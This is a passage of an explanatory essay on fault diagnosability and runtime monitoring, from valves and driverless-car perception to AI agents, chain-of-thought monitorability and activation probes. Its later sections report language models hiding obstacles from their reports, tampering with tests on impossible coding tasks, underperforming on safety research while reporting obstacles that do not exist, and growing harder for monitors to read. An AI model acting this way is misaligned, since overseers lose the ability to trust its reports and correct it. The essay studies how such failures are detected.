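| Working, closed | Command to open | Command, then flow | Working, open |
| Working, open | Valve sticks | Nothing | Stuck open |
| Stuck open | No command | Flow | Stuck open |
| Stuck open | Command to close | Command, then flow | Stuck open |

An engineer tests for diagnosability by running two copies of the diagram side by side, letting the fault occur in only one, and allowing only moves that produce the same observations in both. If the two copies can continue this way forever, the fault is not diagnosable.

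Both copies start at "working, open", and the valve sticks in one of them. With no command, both copies produce "flow" and stay in the same state. They can repeat this step forever, so the fault is not diagnosable. If the controller may never leave the valve open for more than 24 hours, it must send a command to close within that time. The working copy then produces "no flow" and the stuck copy produces "flow", so the fault is diagnosable within 24 hours, even though the sensor and the monitor have not changed.

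This test is practical for fairly large diagrams. The original 1995 method tracks every set of states that fits the observations. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) explains that the number of these sets can grow exponentially. Later methods compare states in pairs and take polynomial time. A diagram with 1,000 states has at most a million ordered pairs of states, but up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets.

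A monitor can pass the test and still be too slow. If the stuck valve can flood a room in an hour, a monitor with a 24-hour delay will not detect it in time to prevent the flood.

A safety case may also rely on the monitor to confirm that no fault has occurred. *Runtime Verification* reports that this ability is equivalent to diagnosability when one monitor receives all the observations. The equivalence does not hold when several monitors each receive only some of the observations and reach their own conclusions. They may then be able to detect every fault but not to confirm that none has occurred, or the reverse.

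### Beliefs about hidden states

Diagnosability depends on what is possible, however unlikely. Suppose the controller has a 1% chance of closing the open valve in any given minute. The valve could stay open forever, so the fault is not diagnosable, yet the chance of 24 hours passing without a closure is only about one in two million. A probabilistic monitor can take this into account.

Such a monitor keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state of the system. At each step it adjusts the belief for changes that may have happened since the last reading. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each state by the probability of the new reading in that state and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

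Suppose that past records give a 97% probability that the cooling system is working, 1% that the pump has failed and 2% that the valve has stuck closed. The flow sensor gives the wrong reading 1% of the time. It now reports "no flow". Out of 10,000 such situations:

- In 9,700 the system works, and the sensor wrongly reports "no flow" in 97 of them.
- In 100 the pump has failed, and the sensor reports "no flow" in 99.
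- In 200 the valve has stuck closed, and the sensor reports "no flow" in 198.

That makes 394 reports of "no flow", so the probability that the system is working has dropped from 97% to 97/394, or about 25%. The probability of a failed pump is now 25% and that of a stuck valve 50%.

Next, a pressure sensor that is right 98% of the time shows normal pressure. After a second update, the probability of a stuck valve is 67%, a working system 33%, and a failed pump less than 1%. Any fault is now much easier to isolate, since only one plausible fault is left, but the total probability of a fault has fallen from 75% to 67%.

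These results depend on the accuracy of the model. If the flow sensor reports "no flow" again a minute later, a model that treats the sensor's errors as independent lowers the probability that the system is working from 25% to about 0.3%. But if the sensor is stuck, the second reading adds no information. A monitor whose model omits this possibility will calculate that a fault is almost certain even when there is none.

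A failure is unobservable if every reading is equally likely with and without it. By Bayes' rule, such readings don't change the probability that the failure has occurred, so the estimate depends entirely on the failure rate that the engineers assumed. Suppose a valve that always stays open has a one-in-10,000 chance of sticking each day. After 1,000 days of normal readings, the probability that it has stuck is about 10%, although an operator who looked only at the readings would see no reason for concern.

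### When some probabilities are unknown

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) extends belief tracking to systems in which some events have known probabilities and others do not. In its example, an aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's perception software reports the vehicle's position with known error rates. Nobody has precise data on how the vehicle will move, so the model lists its possible moves without assigning probabilities to them. A model that combines random events with choices that have no assigned probabilities is called a *Markov decision process*. It is partially observed if the monitor receives only imperfect readings of its state.

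The monitor calculates the risk of a crash under the worst choices the vehicle could have made, given the readings. The aircraft can then abort the landing if the risk is above a threshold. This is cautious, but it can require a huge amount of computation because different choices lead to different beliefs. Junges and colleagues describe a family of models in which 2*n* + 1 states lead to 2ⁿ beliefs that the monitor must track, so a model with 41 states leads to more than a million. Ignoring unlikely states to save computation is unsafe. In one of their examples, rounding a probability of 25% down to zero makes the next observation seem impossible, and the resulting error in the risk has no upper limit.

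Their alternative makes a copy of the model's states for each observation, sends any run that contradicts the observations back to the start, and calculates the highest probability of reaching a dangerous state. Its running time grows only polynomially. They compared the methods on 50 simulated histories per model, allowing one second per observation. On an airport model with about 42,000 states, belief tracking exceeded the limit on all 50 histories within the first 100 observations, while the faster version of the alternative completed 500 observations on all 50. On a robot-navigation model with about 377,000 states, belief tracking completed all 50 and the alternative at most 45. Model size therefore matters less than how strongly the open choices affect the belief.

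These calculations take the model as given, and Junges and colleagues leave learned models to future work. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses that problem.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply the idea of hidden states to AI risk itself. Their monitor predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the actual interaction departs from the prediction, and updates its estimates of three slowly changing sources of risk: the datasets, the hardware and the model. The operator can then restrict whichever source seems responsible. Banerjee and Raju support the framework with theorems that hold under stated assumptions and with an illustrative example.

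The main difficulty is isolating the cause of a failure. Suppose a chatbot starts giving worse medical advice, and the cause could be either outdated training data or a flawed training method. If both would produce the same answers, the answers cannot change the relative probabilities of the two causes, and the monitor's conclusion will reflect what the engineers already believed. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behavior alone may not settle how much each source contributes, and they present dividing risk among the sources as a practical tool for budgeting it. This is a reasonable way to decide which source to investigate first, but it is weak evidence that the other two are sound.

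Banerjee and Raju also describe work by Dixon that treats an AI agent as a partially observed Markov decision process and uses a language model to approximate the belief updates. This avoids writing down every probability, but the operator then has to check the language model's estimates too.

### Diagnosis by mutual checking

Some systems have no trusted monitor, only components that can test one another. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied when the results of such tests are enough to identify the faulty components. According to Ahlswede and Aydinian, in *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks*, the 1967 paper assumes that a fault-free component always tests another correctly, while a faulty one may give any result.

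If up to *t* of *n* components may be faulty, identifying them all from one round of tests requires

*n* ≥ 2*t* + 1

The faulty components can be identified from test results only if the fault-free components are in the majority. Suppose four components test one another and up to two may be faulty. A and B pass each other and fail C and D, while C and D pass each other and fail A and B. These results fit a fault in A and B just as well as a fault in C and D, so no analysis can tell which pair is faulty. The same problem arises whenever the components can be split into two groups of at most *t*, where *t* is the largest number that may be faulty.

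Three components are enough to identify one fault. Suppose A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. C fails A, and B passes C. If C were faulty, B would have failed it. If B were faulty, C would be sound and would have passed A. So A is faulty, whatever result it gave for B.

A majority is not enough by itself, since each component also needs at least *t* others to test it. Hakimi and Amin proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974) that these two conditions together are sufficient if no two components test each other.

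Detecting that a fault exists requires fewer components than identifying which ones are faulty. If every component tests every other, one sound component is enough to ensure that a fault in another causes a failed test. Three components can therefore detect up to two faults, but identifying both faulty components takes five.

The bound does not apply directly to a group of language models that review one another's work, because it assumes that sound testers are always right. A model that is working as intended can still accept another model's wrong answer. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so there may be no sound majority.

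### Mutual checking in driverless cars

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone adapted this theory to the software that detects a driverless car's surroundings in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020). Unlike identical processors, a camera and a radar produce different kinds of output, and their outputs change over time. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone tested a fuller version in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

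The monitored system had four modules. Three detected obstacles, using lidar (laser ranging), camera and radar respectively, and the fourth combined their results. Each module's output could fail by missing or inventing an obstacle, misplacing one by more than 2.5 metres, or mislabelling one. Three tests compared the number, positions and labels of the obstacles in each of the six pairs of outputs, for 18 tests in all.

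How many failures the tests can identify depends on how reliable the tests are. If a test fails whenever at least one of the failures it covers is present, the results always identify the active failure modes when there are five or fewer. If a test may pass when both outputs are wrong in the same way, the results are guaranteed to identify them only when there are three or fewer. If a test may pass no matter which failures are present, there is no guarantee.

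Because real tests are sometimes wrong, Antonante and colleagues also tried methods that estimate the most likely set of failures. They simulated ten difficult scenarios, such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and ran the tests every 0.3 seconds. The simulator supplied the true position of every obstacle, so they could check the monitor's conclusions.

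The paper's best method for identifying failures used a *factor graph*, a probability model that links each failure mode to the tests it affects. It correctly classified 93.3% of failure modes as present or absent, compared with 84.9% for a rule that treats both outputs as faulty whenever a test fails. But a rule that treats only the less reliable output as faulty reached 92.4%, so the factor graph improved little on ranking the sensors by reliability. High accuracy is also easier to reach when most failure modes are usually absent. The factor graph identified about 67% of the failures that occurred.

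The order was reversed for detection. The rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails was right 89.1% of the time, while the factor graph was right only 76.7% because it sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. The simpler rule would therefore be better for a car that brakes after any perception failure, even though the factor graph would be more useful to an engineer looking for the cause.

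Antonante and colleagues also give a statistical bound on the average number of mistakes in future use. For a sample of 1,650 snapshots and 16 failure modes, the bound at 95% confidence is about half a mistake per snapshot above the measured average. It assumes that the snapshots are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving. Snapshots taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same scenario are unlikely to be independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

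In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The camera missed it but the radar detected it, and the disagreement raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped, although the deer was still there and the car was closer to it. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

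### What a better algorithm cannot do

A monitor raises an alarm just as often when an unobservable failure is present as when it is absent, because its observations are the same in both cases. To detect 90% of such failures, it would have to raise false alarms in 90% of the corresponding fault-free cases. More computing power, more training data or a larger model cannot change this.

A better algorithm can still help if the existing one ignores some of the available information. While the deer was outside the radar's view, the three sensors' outputs were consistent with an empty road only if their earlier outputs were ignored. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor could take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to have vanished. An operator should therefore check whether the monitor uses all the available measurements, including earlier ones, before concluding that a failure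 is unobservable.

If it does, the operator has three options:

- **Add a measurement.** The pressure sensor reveals a failed pump that a stuck flow sensor would hide. Similarly, an independent record of the commands an AI agent has run can expose a false report that it ran a safety check.
- **Run a test.** Closing the valve briefly shows whether it has stuck open, and periodic tests do this on a schedule.
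- **Limit the use of the system.** If the operator runs the machine only at loads it can survive without cooling, a hidden failure of the pump no longer leads to overheating.

Limits on use can also make a failure observable, as the ban on leaving the valve open for more than 24 hours did. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) point out in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* that engineers often design the controller and the diagnostic system separately, and that this may significantly affect which faults can be diagnosed. They propose designing the two together. For an AI agent, this could mean allowing only those actions whose results another program can check.

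### Systems without a complete model

To prove that a failure is diagnosable, engineers need a model that lists the system's states, the possible changes between them, and the observations that each produces. They can write such a model for a pump but not for a large neural network, because nobody has fully listed its failure modes. Having every number in the network does not solve this, because some failures also depend on facts outside it. For example, whether a court quotation is invented depends partly on the court's records.

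Antonante and colleagues also assume that designers know the possible failure modes. They don't consider this restrictive, because designers can always add an "unknown failure mode" to the list. This makes the list formally complete but gives no assurance that the monitor would detect an unknown failure, because nobody knows which tests such a failure would affect.

It is much easier to show that a monitor can miss a failure than to prove that it catches every one, because one example is enough. Suppose a monitor reads only an agent's messages, and the agent reports that all the software tests have passed. The agent could send the same messages whether or not it had run the tests, so the monitor cannot reliably detect a false report. Showing this requires no understanding of how the agent works, so operators of AI systems can often find such gaps in their monitoring.

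Engineers can also apply the full theory to the conventional software around the AI. Suppose an agent is allowed to delete a customer's records only after a backup program has confirmed that a copy exists. Engineers can draw a state diagram of the permissions, backups and deletions, and test whether a deletion without a backup would always show up in the log, whatever the agent does. But the log would look normal if the agent made a proper backup and then deleted the wrong customer's records.

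## Indirect signals of failure in AI systems

Pressure drops when a cooling pump fails, but no reading changes in the same way when an image classifier mistakes a truck for a plane. The classifier returns one of its permitted labels in the usual format and time, with no error message. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, describe such failures as silent, meaning that the system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their quality gets worse.

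Engineers can check conventional software against its specification. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learned model has no complete specification because it learns from examples instead of following written rules. To check whether an image contains a pedestrian, a monitor needs another way of recognizing pedestrians, and if a better one existed, the developers would probably have used it already. The correct answer may become known only weeks later, as when a patient returns to hospital, or never, as when nobody looks up a reference in a report.

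A monitor must therefore rely on *indirect signals*, which are measurements used in place of observing the failure itself. Judging a signal requires both its coverage and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm. A monitor that rejects 40% of outputs at random detects about 40% of the errors, but it also rejects about 40% of the correct outputs. A signal is informative only if its coverage is higher than its false-alarm rate.

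### Unfamiliar inputs

Models tend to make more errors on inputs unlike their training data. *Out-of-distribution detection* means looking for such inputs. A simple monitor calculates a few properties of each input, such as the brightness of an image, and raises an alarm if any falls outside the usual range in the training data.

Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways. Ferreira and colleagues' survey gives the examples of an overturned truck and a dog on the road when the model has no category for dogs. Fog or a faulty camera can also make a familiar scene look different, and an attacker can alter an image to cause an error. A brightness check may detect fog but will miss an overturned truck on a clear day.

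Even a perfect check for unfamiliar inputs would be an imperfect check for errors, according to Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. One of their classifiers labels 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 80.4% of the same images at twice the brightness. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 images of each kind and raises an alarm for every brightened image and no others:

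| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image, no alarm | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened image, alarm | 804 | 196 |

Although the monitor makes no mistakes at its own task, it detects only 196 of the 259 errors (76%) and rejects 804 of the 1,741 correct outputs (46%). If only one image in ten is brightened, the share of errors it detects falls to 26%, because most errors then occur on ordinary images.

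Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using two types of neural network and 27 sets of such images. When the images showed objects outside the model's categories, every alarm on them was justified, since any label the model gave was wrong. But median coverage was below 93%, because the model also made errors on familiar images. Coverage was lower still when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker. They also compared six real monitors and found that those best at detecting unfamiliar images were not always the best at detecting errors. An operator who chooses a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images may therefore miss the one that best detects errors.

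In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested input checks on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training, and counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a false one. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

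One check compared the aircraft's position and angle with the limits of a normal approach. It detected 23% of the errors and rejected 20% of the correct outputs. A second check measured each image's brightness, color saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It detected 20% of the errors and rejected 19% of the correct outputs. Both were barely better than rejecting images at random.

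The image check did better when conditions changed drastically. With the heaviest of three levels of added noise, the model was wrong on 82% of the images, and the check rejected all of them. But with the lightest noise, the model was still right on 68% of the images, and the check rejected nearly all of those. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, the check rejected 16% of the wrong outputs and 22% of the correct ones, which is worse than chance.

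Input checks are still a reasonable precaution. If nobody has tested the model in fog, the operator does not know how accurate it is there, so it is reasonable not to rely on it even if many of its outputs would have been right. This justifies limiting where the system operates, but it does not show that the monitor can detect errors within those limits.

### Confidence, disagreement and consistency

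Other monitors examine what the model produces. The simplest use its *confidence*. A classifier typically scores each possible label and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest percentage is below a threshold.

A model's confidence can signal failures only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A *calibrated* model, whose outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, may not meet this condition. If every output has a confidence of 99% and one in 100 is wrong, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which output is wrong. Neural networks can also be highly confident in wrong answers. When an object detector misses a pedestrian altogether, it may produce no detection, and therefore no confidence score, for that pedestrian.

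*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of three monitors on 79 datasets. One monitor used the classifier's inputs, one its internal values and one its outputs. None was more accurate than a random monitor.

A second approach is to run another model and raise an alarm when the two disagree. Suppose each of two models is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and they make the same mistake on 20 of them. The second model is right on the first model's other 30 errors, so disagreement reveals 60% of the first model's errors. The second model's other 30 errors cause false alarms, so half of all alarms are false. The result depends mainly on how many errors the models share.

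*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer uses examples with known answers to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time. A large set can trigger an alarm. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the sets may contain the right answer much less often for rare and dangerous kinds of cases. The 90% rate also holds only if future cases resemble the examples.

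*Consistency checks* flag outputs that break a physical or logical rule. For example, a pedestrian should not vanish between two video frames, and the items on an invoice should add up to its total. An exact rule such as the invoice total causes few false alarms, and engineers can verify the program that checks it. But a consistency check misses errors that don't break its rule, such as a pedestrian the model fails to detect in every frame, or a wrong price on an invoice that still adds up correctly.

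Dario and colleagues' third monitor used the runway model's internal values. For correct detections in the training data, they recorded the range of values in the network's last layer. The monitor raised an alarm when a new detection fell outside these ranges. The table gives the results for this monitor alone and in combination with the two input checks, recalculated from the paper's figures:

| Monitor | Errors detected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted images |
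|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position and angle | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Position and internal values | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The internal values were the most informative single signal. Dario and colleagues consider the three monitors complementary because each detects errors that the others miss, but random rejections would also catch some of those errors. Adding the image check to the other two monitors raised the share of errors detected from 37% to 48% without making the accepted outputs any more reliable. With all three monitors, the system would have rejected 41% of its images to reduce the error rate of the rest from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

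A similar monitor did much better in Guérin and colleagues' tests, where it detected 77% of errors on average and 68% of its alarms were correct. Those tests contained many more images that were deliberately unlike the training data. A monitor's coverage on such a test may therefore be a poor predictor of its coverage in ordinary operation.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

An operator can sometimes act on an estimate of how often the model is wrong, even without knowing which outputs are wrong. For example, a car could slow down in conditions where its software often misreads road signs.

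Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe how to train a monitor to make such an estimate. They add haze and blur, in different combinations and strengths, to road-sign images with known labels. They then measure the sign classifier's accuracy on each degraded set, and train a second model to recognize from an image which of three bands the accuracy falls into. Above 70% the car drives normally, from 40% to 70% it drives with a lower top speed, and below 40% it hands control to a person or stops.

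The monitor doesn't need correct labels once the car is on the road, but it assumes that real degradation resembles the simulated kind. It also estimates accuracy for a type of image, so it can't identify an individual sign that the classifier misreads in clear weather.

A related method divides operation into situations and tracks how often each occurs. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 10% in rain, and a tenth of the pedestrians it encounters are in the rain. Its average miss rate is 1.9%. If the share in the rain rises to half, the operator can calculate, without checking any new detections, that the average has risen to 5.5%. *CUBICS* keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, because a single average can hide a weakness in one of them. It also records how uncertain each estimate is. The usual formula puts the share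 of uncertainty at 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* checked results, or 10% after 18 and 1% after 198.

The calculation assumes that the miss rate in each situation stays the same. If a software update makes the detector worse in the rain, the weather records will not show it, and the operator needs new results that can be checked against correct answers.

### A clinical model whose outcomes arrive weeks later

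Correct answers often arrive too late to prevent the first harm. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need to return within 30 days of discharge, and nurses phone those at high predicted risk. The dangerous failure is a low predicted risk for a patient who then has to return. The model gives 40 patients a day a low predicted risk, and normally 5% of them return. On 1 March a local clinic that cared for recovering patients closes, and the share who return rises to 10%.

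The patients' records look the same as before, so input checks detect nothing unusual. The model's confidence doesn't change, and neither does any estimate of its accuracy based only on the records and predictions. The closure has changed how the records relate to the outcomes, and detecting that change requires data on the outcomes.

The hospital has complete outcomes for the first day's patients on 31 March. By then it has sent home 1,200 patients with low predictions, and about 120 of them will return instead of the usual 60. Even then, it cannot rely on testing each day's results for an unusual number of returns, because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm per day has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days.

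A *sequential test* accounts for repeated checking. In Abraham Wald's version from the 1940s, the hospital starts with the number 1 and updates it for each patient. If the patient returned, the hospital multiplies the number by 2, because a return is twice as likely at a rate of 10% as at 5%. If the patient did not return, it multiplies by 0.947, which is 90% divided by 95%. It raises an alarm if the number reaches 100. If the true rate is still 5%, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1%.

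If the rate has doubled, the number reaches 100 after about 220 patients on average, which takes six days. The alarm therefore comes about 36 days after the clinic closed, and 30 of those days are the wait for outcomes. A better statistical test could shorten the delay by only a few days.

Counting early returns would save more time. If a third of the returns happen within a week, the hospital can test for a rise in seven-day returns from 1.7% to 3.3%. Seven-day returns are rarer, so the test needs about 700 patients, or 17 to 18 days of admissions. But it can start after one week instead of 30 days, so the alarm comes after about 25 days.

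The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the hospital knows the normal rate and one patient's return does not make another's more likely, as it could in a flu outbreak. The test would also react slowly if it had already run for a year when the rate changed, because the number tends to shrink toward zero while the rate is normal. Operators often solve this by resetting the number to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the test will then raise false alarms sooner or later.

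The hospital could also apply a sequential test to estimated errors instead of waiting for real ones. This removes the delay, but the test then detects a problem only if the estimate rises, and the clinic's closure would not have raised it.

High predictions are also hard to check, because a correct one looks like a false alarm if a nurse's call prevents the patient's return. Patients with low predictions receive no call, so the hospital gets a clearer record of those who return despite a low prediction, the failures it most needs to know about.

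### Texts and actions of language models

A second model, called a *classifier*, can read a request to a language model or the model's answer and estimate the probability that it belongs to a prohibited category, such as instructions for making a weapon. This can work well when the harm is apparent from the text, but not when an answer contains an invented court quotation, because detecting the invention would require looking up the quotation.

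False alarms are a serious problem when failures are rare. Take the company whose AI agent performs a million actions a month, 100 of which are dangerous errors. A classifier with 99% coverage and a 1% false-alarm rate would detect 99 of the errors but raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. For about half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01%.

Agents also leave records, such as logs of the commands they ran and the files they opened. A monitor can compare these records with what the agent was supposed to do or said it did. If the log is complete and the agent cannot alter it, the monitor can catch every false claim by the agent that it ran tests, with few false alarms.

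A record of an action is often poor evidence of its result. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that closes its gripper without securing a cup. The log correctly records that the gripper closed, but the robot needs separate evidence, such as touch sensor readings, that it is holding anything. Similarly, a log may show that an agent ran the tests but not that the tests were adequate.

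Sometimes the result itself is suspicious. OpenAI's researchers gave models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so if the tests passed, the model must have tampered with them or cheated another way. An operator can occasionally mix such tasks into an agent's work, but this reveals only cheating on those tasks.

### Self-reports

The easiest signal to collect is the agent's own account of its work. Relying on it assumes that the agent has the relevant information and includes it, which recent models do not always do.

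In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. On most other alignment tests, the models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to passages of the card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

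A system can appear to improve because it reports fewer of the obstacles it meets. If an agent meets an obstacle in 10% of its tasks and mentions 90% of those obstacles, 9% of its reports mention an obstacle. If a new version meets obstacles just as often but mentions only 70% of them, the figure drops to 7%, and an operator who counts reported problems may conclude that the new version works better.

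OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 partly because the model did not accurately report what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Agents can also report obstacles that do not exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model doing this on safety research tasks and abandoning solutions that worked. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

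A comparison between tasks revealed a failure that the monitors had missed. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on otherwise matched tasks presented as work on AI capabilities. The reason is uncertain. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model may treat safety research tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. A failure that is hard to recognize in any single session can therefore still be measured across many.

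### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this reasoning for signs of cheating or other misbehavior. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already does this when it trains its models and when it uses agents internally.

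The reasoning needs to contain enough information for a monitor to predict the behavior in question, a property Guan and colleagues call *monitorability*. It doesn't have to be a complete record of how the model reached its answer. In their example, a model multiplying two long numbers may skip 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three main types:

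- **Intervention.** The researchers change the model's instructions and see whether its behavior changes. For example, they tell it that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. The monitor must find evidence that the model then gave wrong answers on purpose.
- **Process.** The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a particular theorem. The monitor must identify the method.
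- **Outcome.** The researchers can establish independently what the model did, as with the impossible coding tasks. The monitor must detect it.

The full paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of positive cases detected × share of negative cases correctly passed

In a simple test of this kind, a monitor's score is its coverage multiplied by one minus its false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that flags everything detects every positive case but scores 0. Neither factor can exceed 1, so neither can be lower than the score. A score of 0.8 therefore means coverage of at least 80% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20%.

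The score does not depend on how common the behavior is, which makes it useful for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it does not measure what share of alarms would be false in operation. The classifier with 99% coverage and a 1% false-alarm rate would score 0.98, even though about 99% of its alarms would be false.

Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers, and monitors given all three generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, so an operator can sometimes improve monitoring by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this uses more computation and slightly reduces the model's abilities. Monitorability was generally low when the reasoning was short or the monitor was given only actions, and Guan and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would be reliable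 enough for future systems.

The results also varied by type of behavior. Monitorability was very low in a test of whether a monitor could tell that a model had changed its moral judgments to please a user. An average over all the tests can therefore hide a failure that the monitor usually misses.

OpenAI also tried asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done something "sketchy". This improved monitoring, but mostly because of what the model wrote in its reasoning about the question, and the answers alone helped less. Written reasoning is thus a better source of evidence than self-reports, at least for the models OpenAI tested.

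A monitor can get a low score even when it has missed nothing. In the intervention tests, the model answers each question 30 times with the changed instructions and 30 times without. Even if the change has no effect, it will seem to have one on many questions by chance, and the monitor then loses points for failing to find it. Guan and colleagues later corrected this by using 60% of the answers to select questions with a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. In one test, monitorability had seemed to decline late in training, but after the correction, too few questions showed a real effect to give a reliable score.

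*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks. The ratings are easy to obtain and don't require examples of misbehavior. But reasoning that fully explains how to solve a problem may still leave out a second aim, so a high rating is only indirect evidence that a monitor would detect misbehavior.

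Newer models may be harder to monitor. The model card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says its evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests that told them to.

### Internal activations

A monitor can also use a language model's *activations*, the numbers its network calculates while producing text. Developers collect activations from examples of, say, true and false reports, and train a small classifier called a *probe* to distinguish the two kinds of report. The probe might detect a false report even if the text gives no sign of it.

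This works only if the activations differ between the two cases, and differ in much the same way in operation as in the examples. If a model has learned something false, its activations may be the same when it states that as when it states something true. A probe also has to be retrained, or at least checked, when the developer changes the model.

A monitor of internal values can fail when conditions change. Under the heaviest noise in the runway test, the monitor detected only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct outputs. It examined the values associated with each detected runway, so it probably had nothing to examine when the model found no runway. OpenAI considers monitors of reasoning and monitors of internal values complementary, and suggests using its evaluations to compare them.

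### Comparison with engineered components

Safety standards require 90% or 99% detection at their stricter levels. The three runway monitors together reached 48%, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images typically missed more than 7% of errors. The gap is large, although the percentages measure different things.

The standards' figures are for hardware faults, while the figures for AI monitors are for errors on a set of test cases, many of them harmless. In the runway test, a slightly misplaced outline and a missed runway both counted as errors. The monitors' coverage of dangerous errors could therefore be higher or lower than 48%.

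Hardware faults also tend to last, so a self-test has many chances to find a stuck sensor before the sensor is needed. An AI model's error may affect only a single image or action. If the runway model made the same error in ten successive images, and the monitors had an independent 48% chance of detecting it each time, they would have a 99.9% chance of detecting it at least once. But successive images look much alike, so monitors that miss the error in the first will often miss it in the rest.

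Most AI monitors can reach any coverage if the operator accepts enough false alarms. A runway monitor that rejected every image would have 100% coverage, but the aircraft could never use its runway detector. A claim of 90% or 99% coverage therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and a description of the test cases.

Operators can rarely get these figures from actual use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 publications that present a method or tool for monitoring machine learning in production. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate the monitor in live operation. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside the academic literature, including vendors' claims about their own products.

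## Periodic tests for faults that monitoring does not show

Engineers assume that safety equipment will develop faults that nobody notices, so they test for such faults on a schedule. A shutdown valve on a pipeline, for example, may stay open for years. If it sticks, nothing changes until the pressure rises and the valve fails to close. To find the fault sooner, somebody has to try closing the valve. Engineers call this kind of *periodic test* a proof test.

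### How the test interval affects the probability of failure

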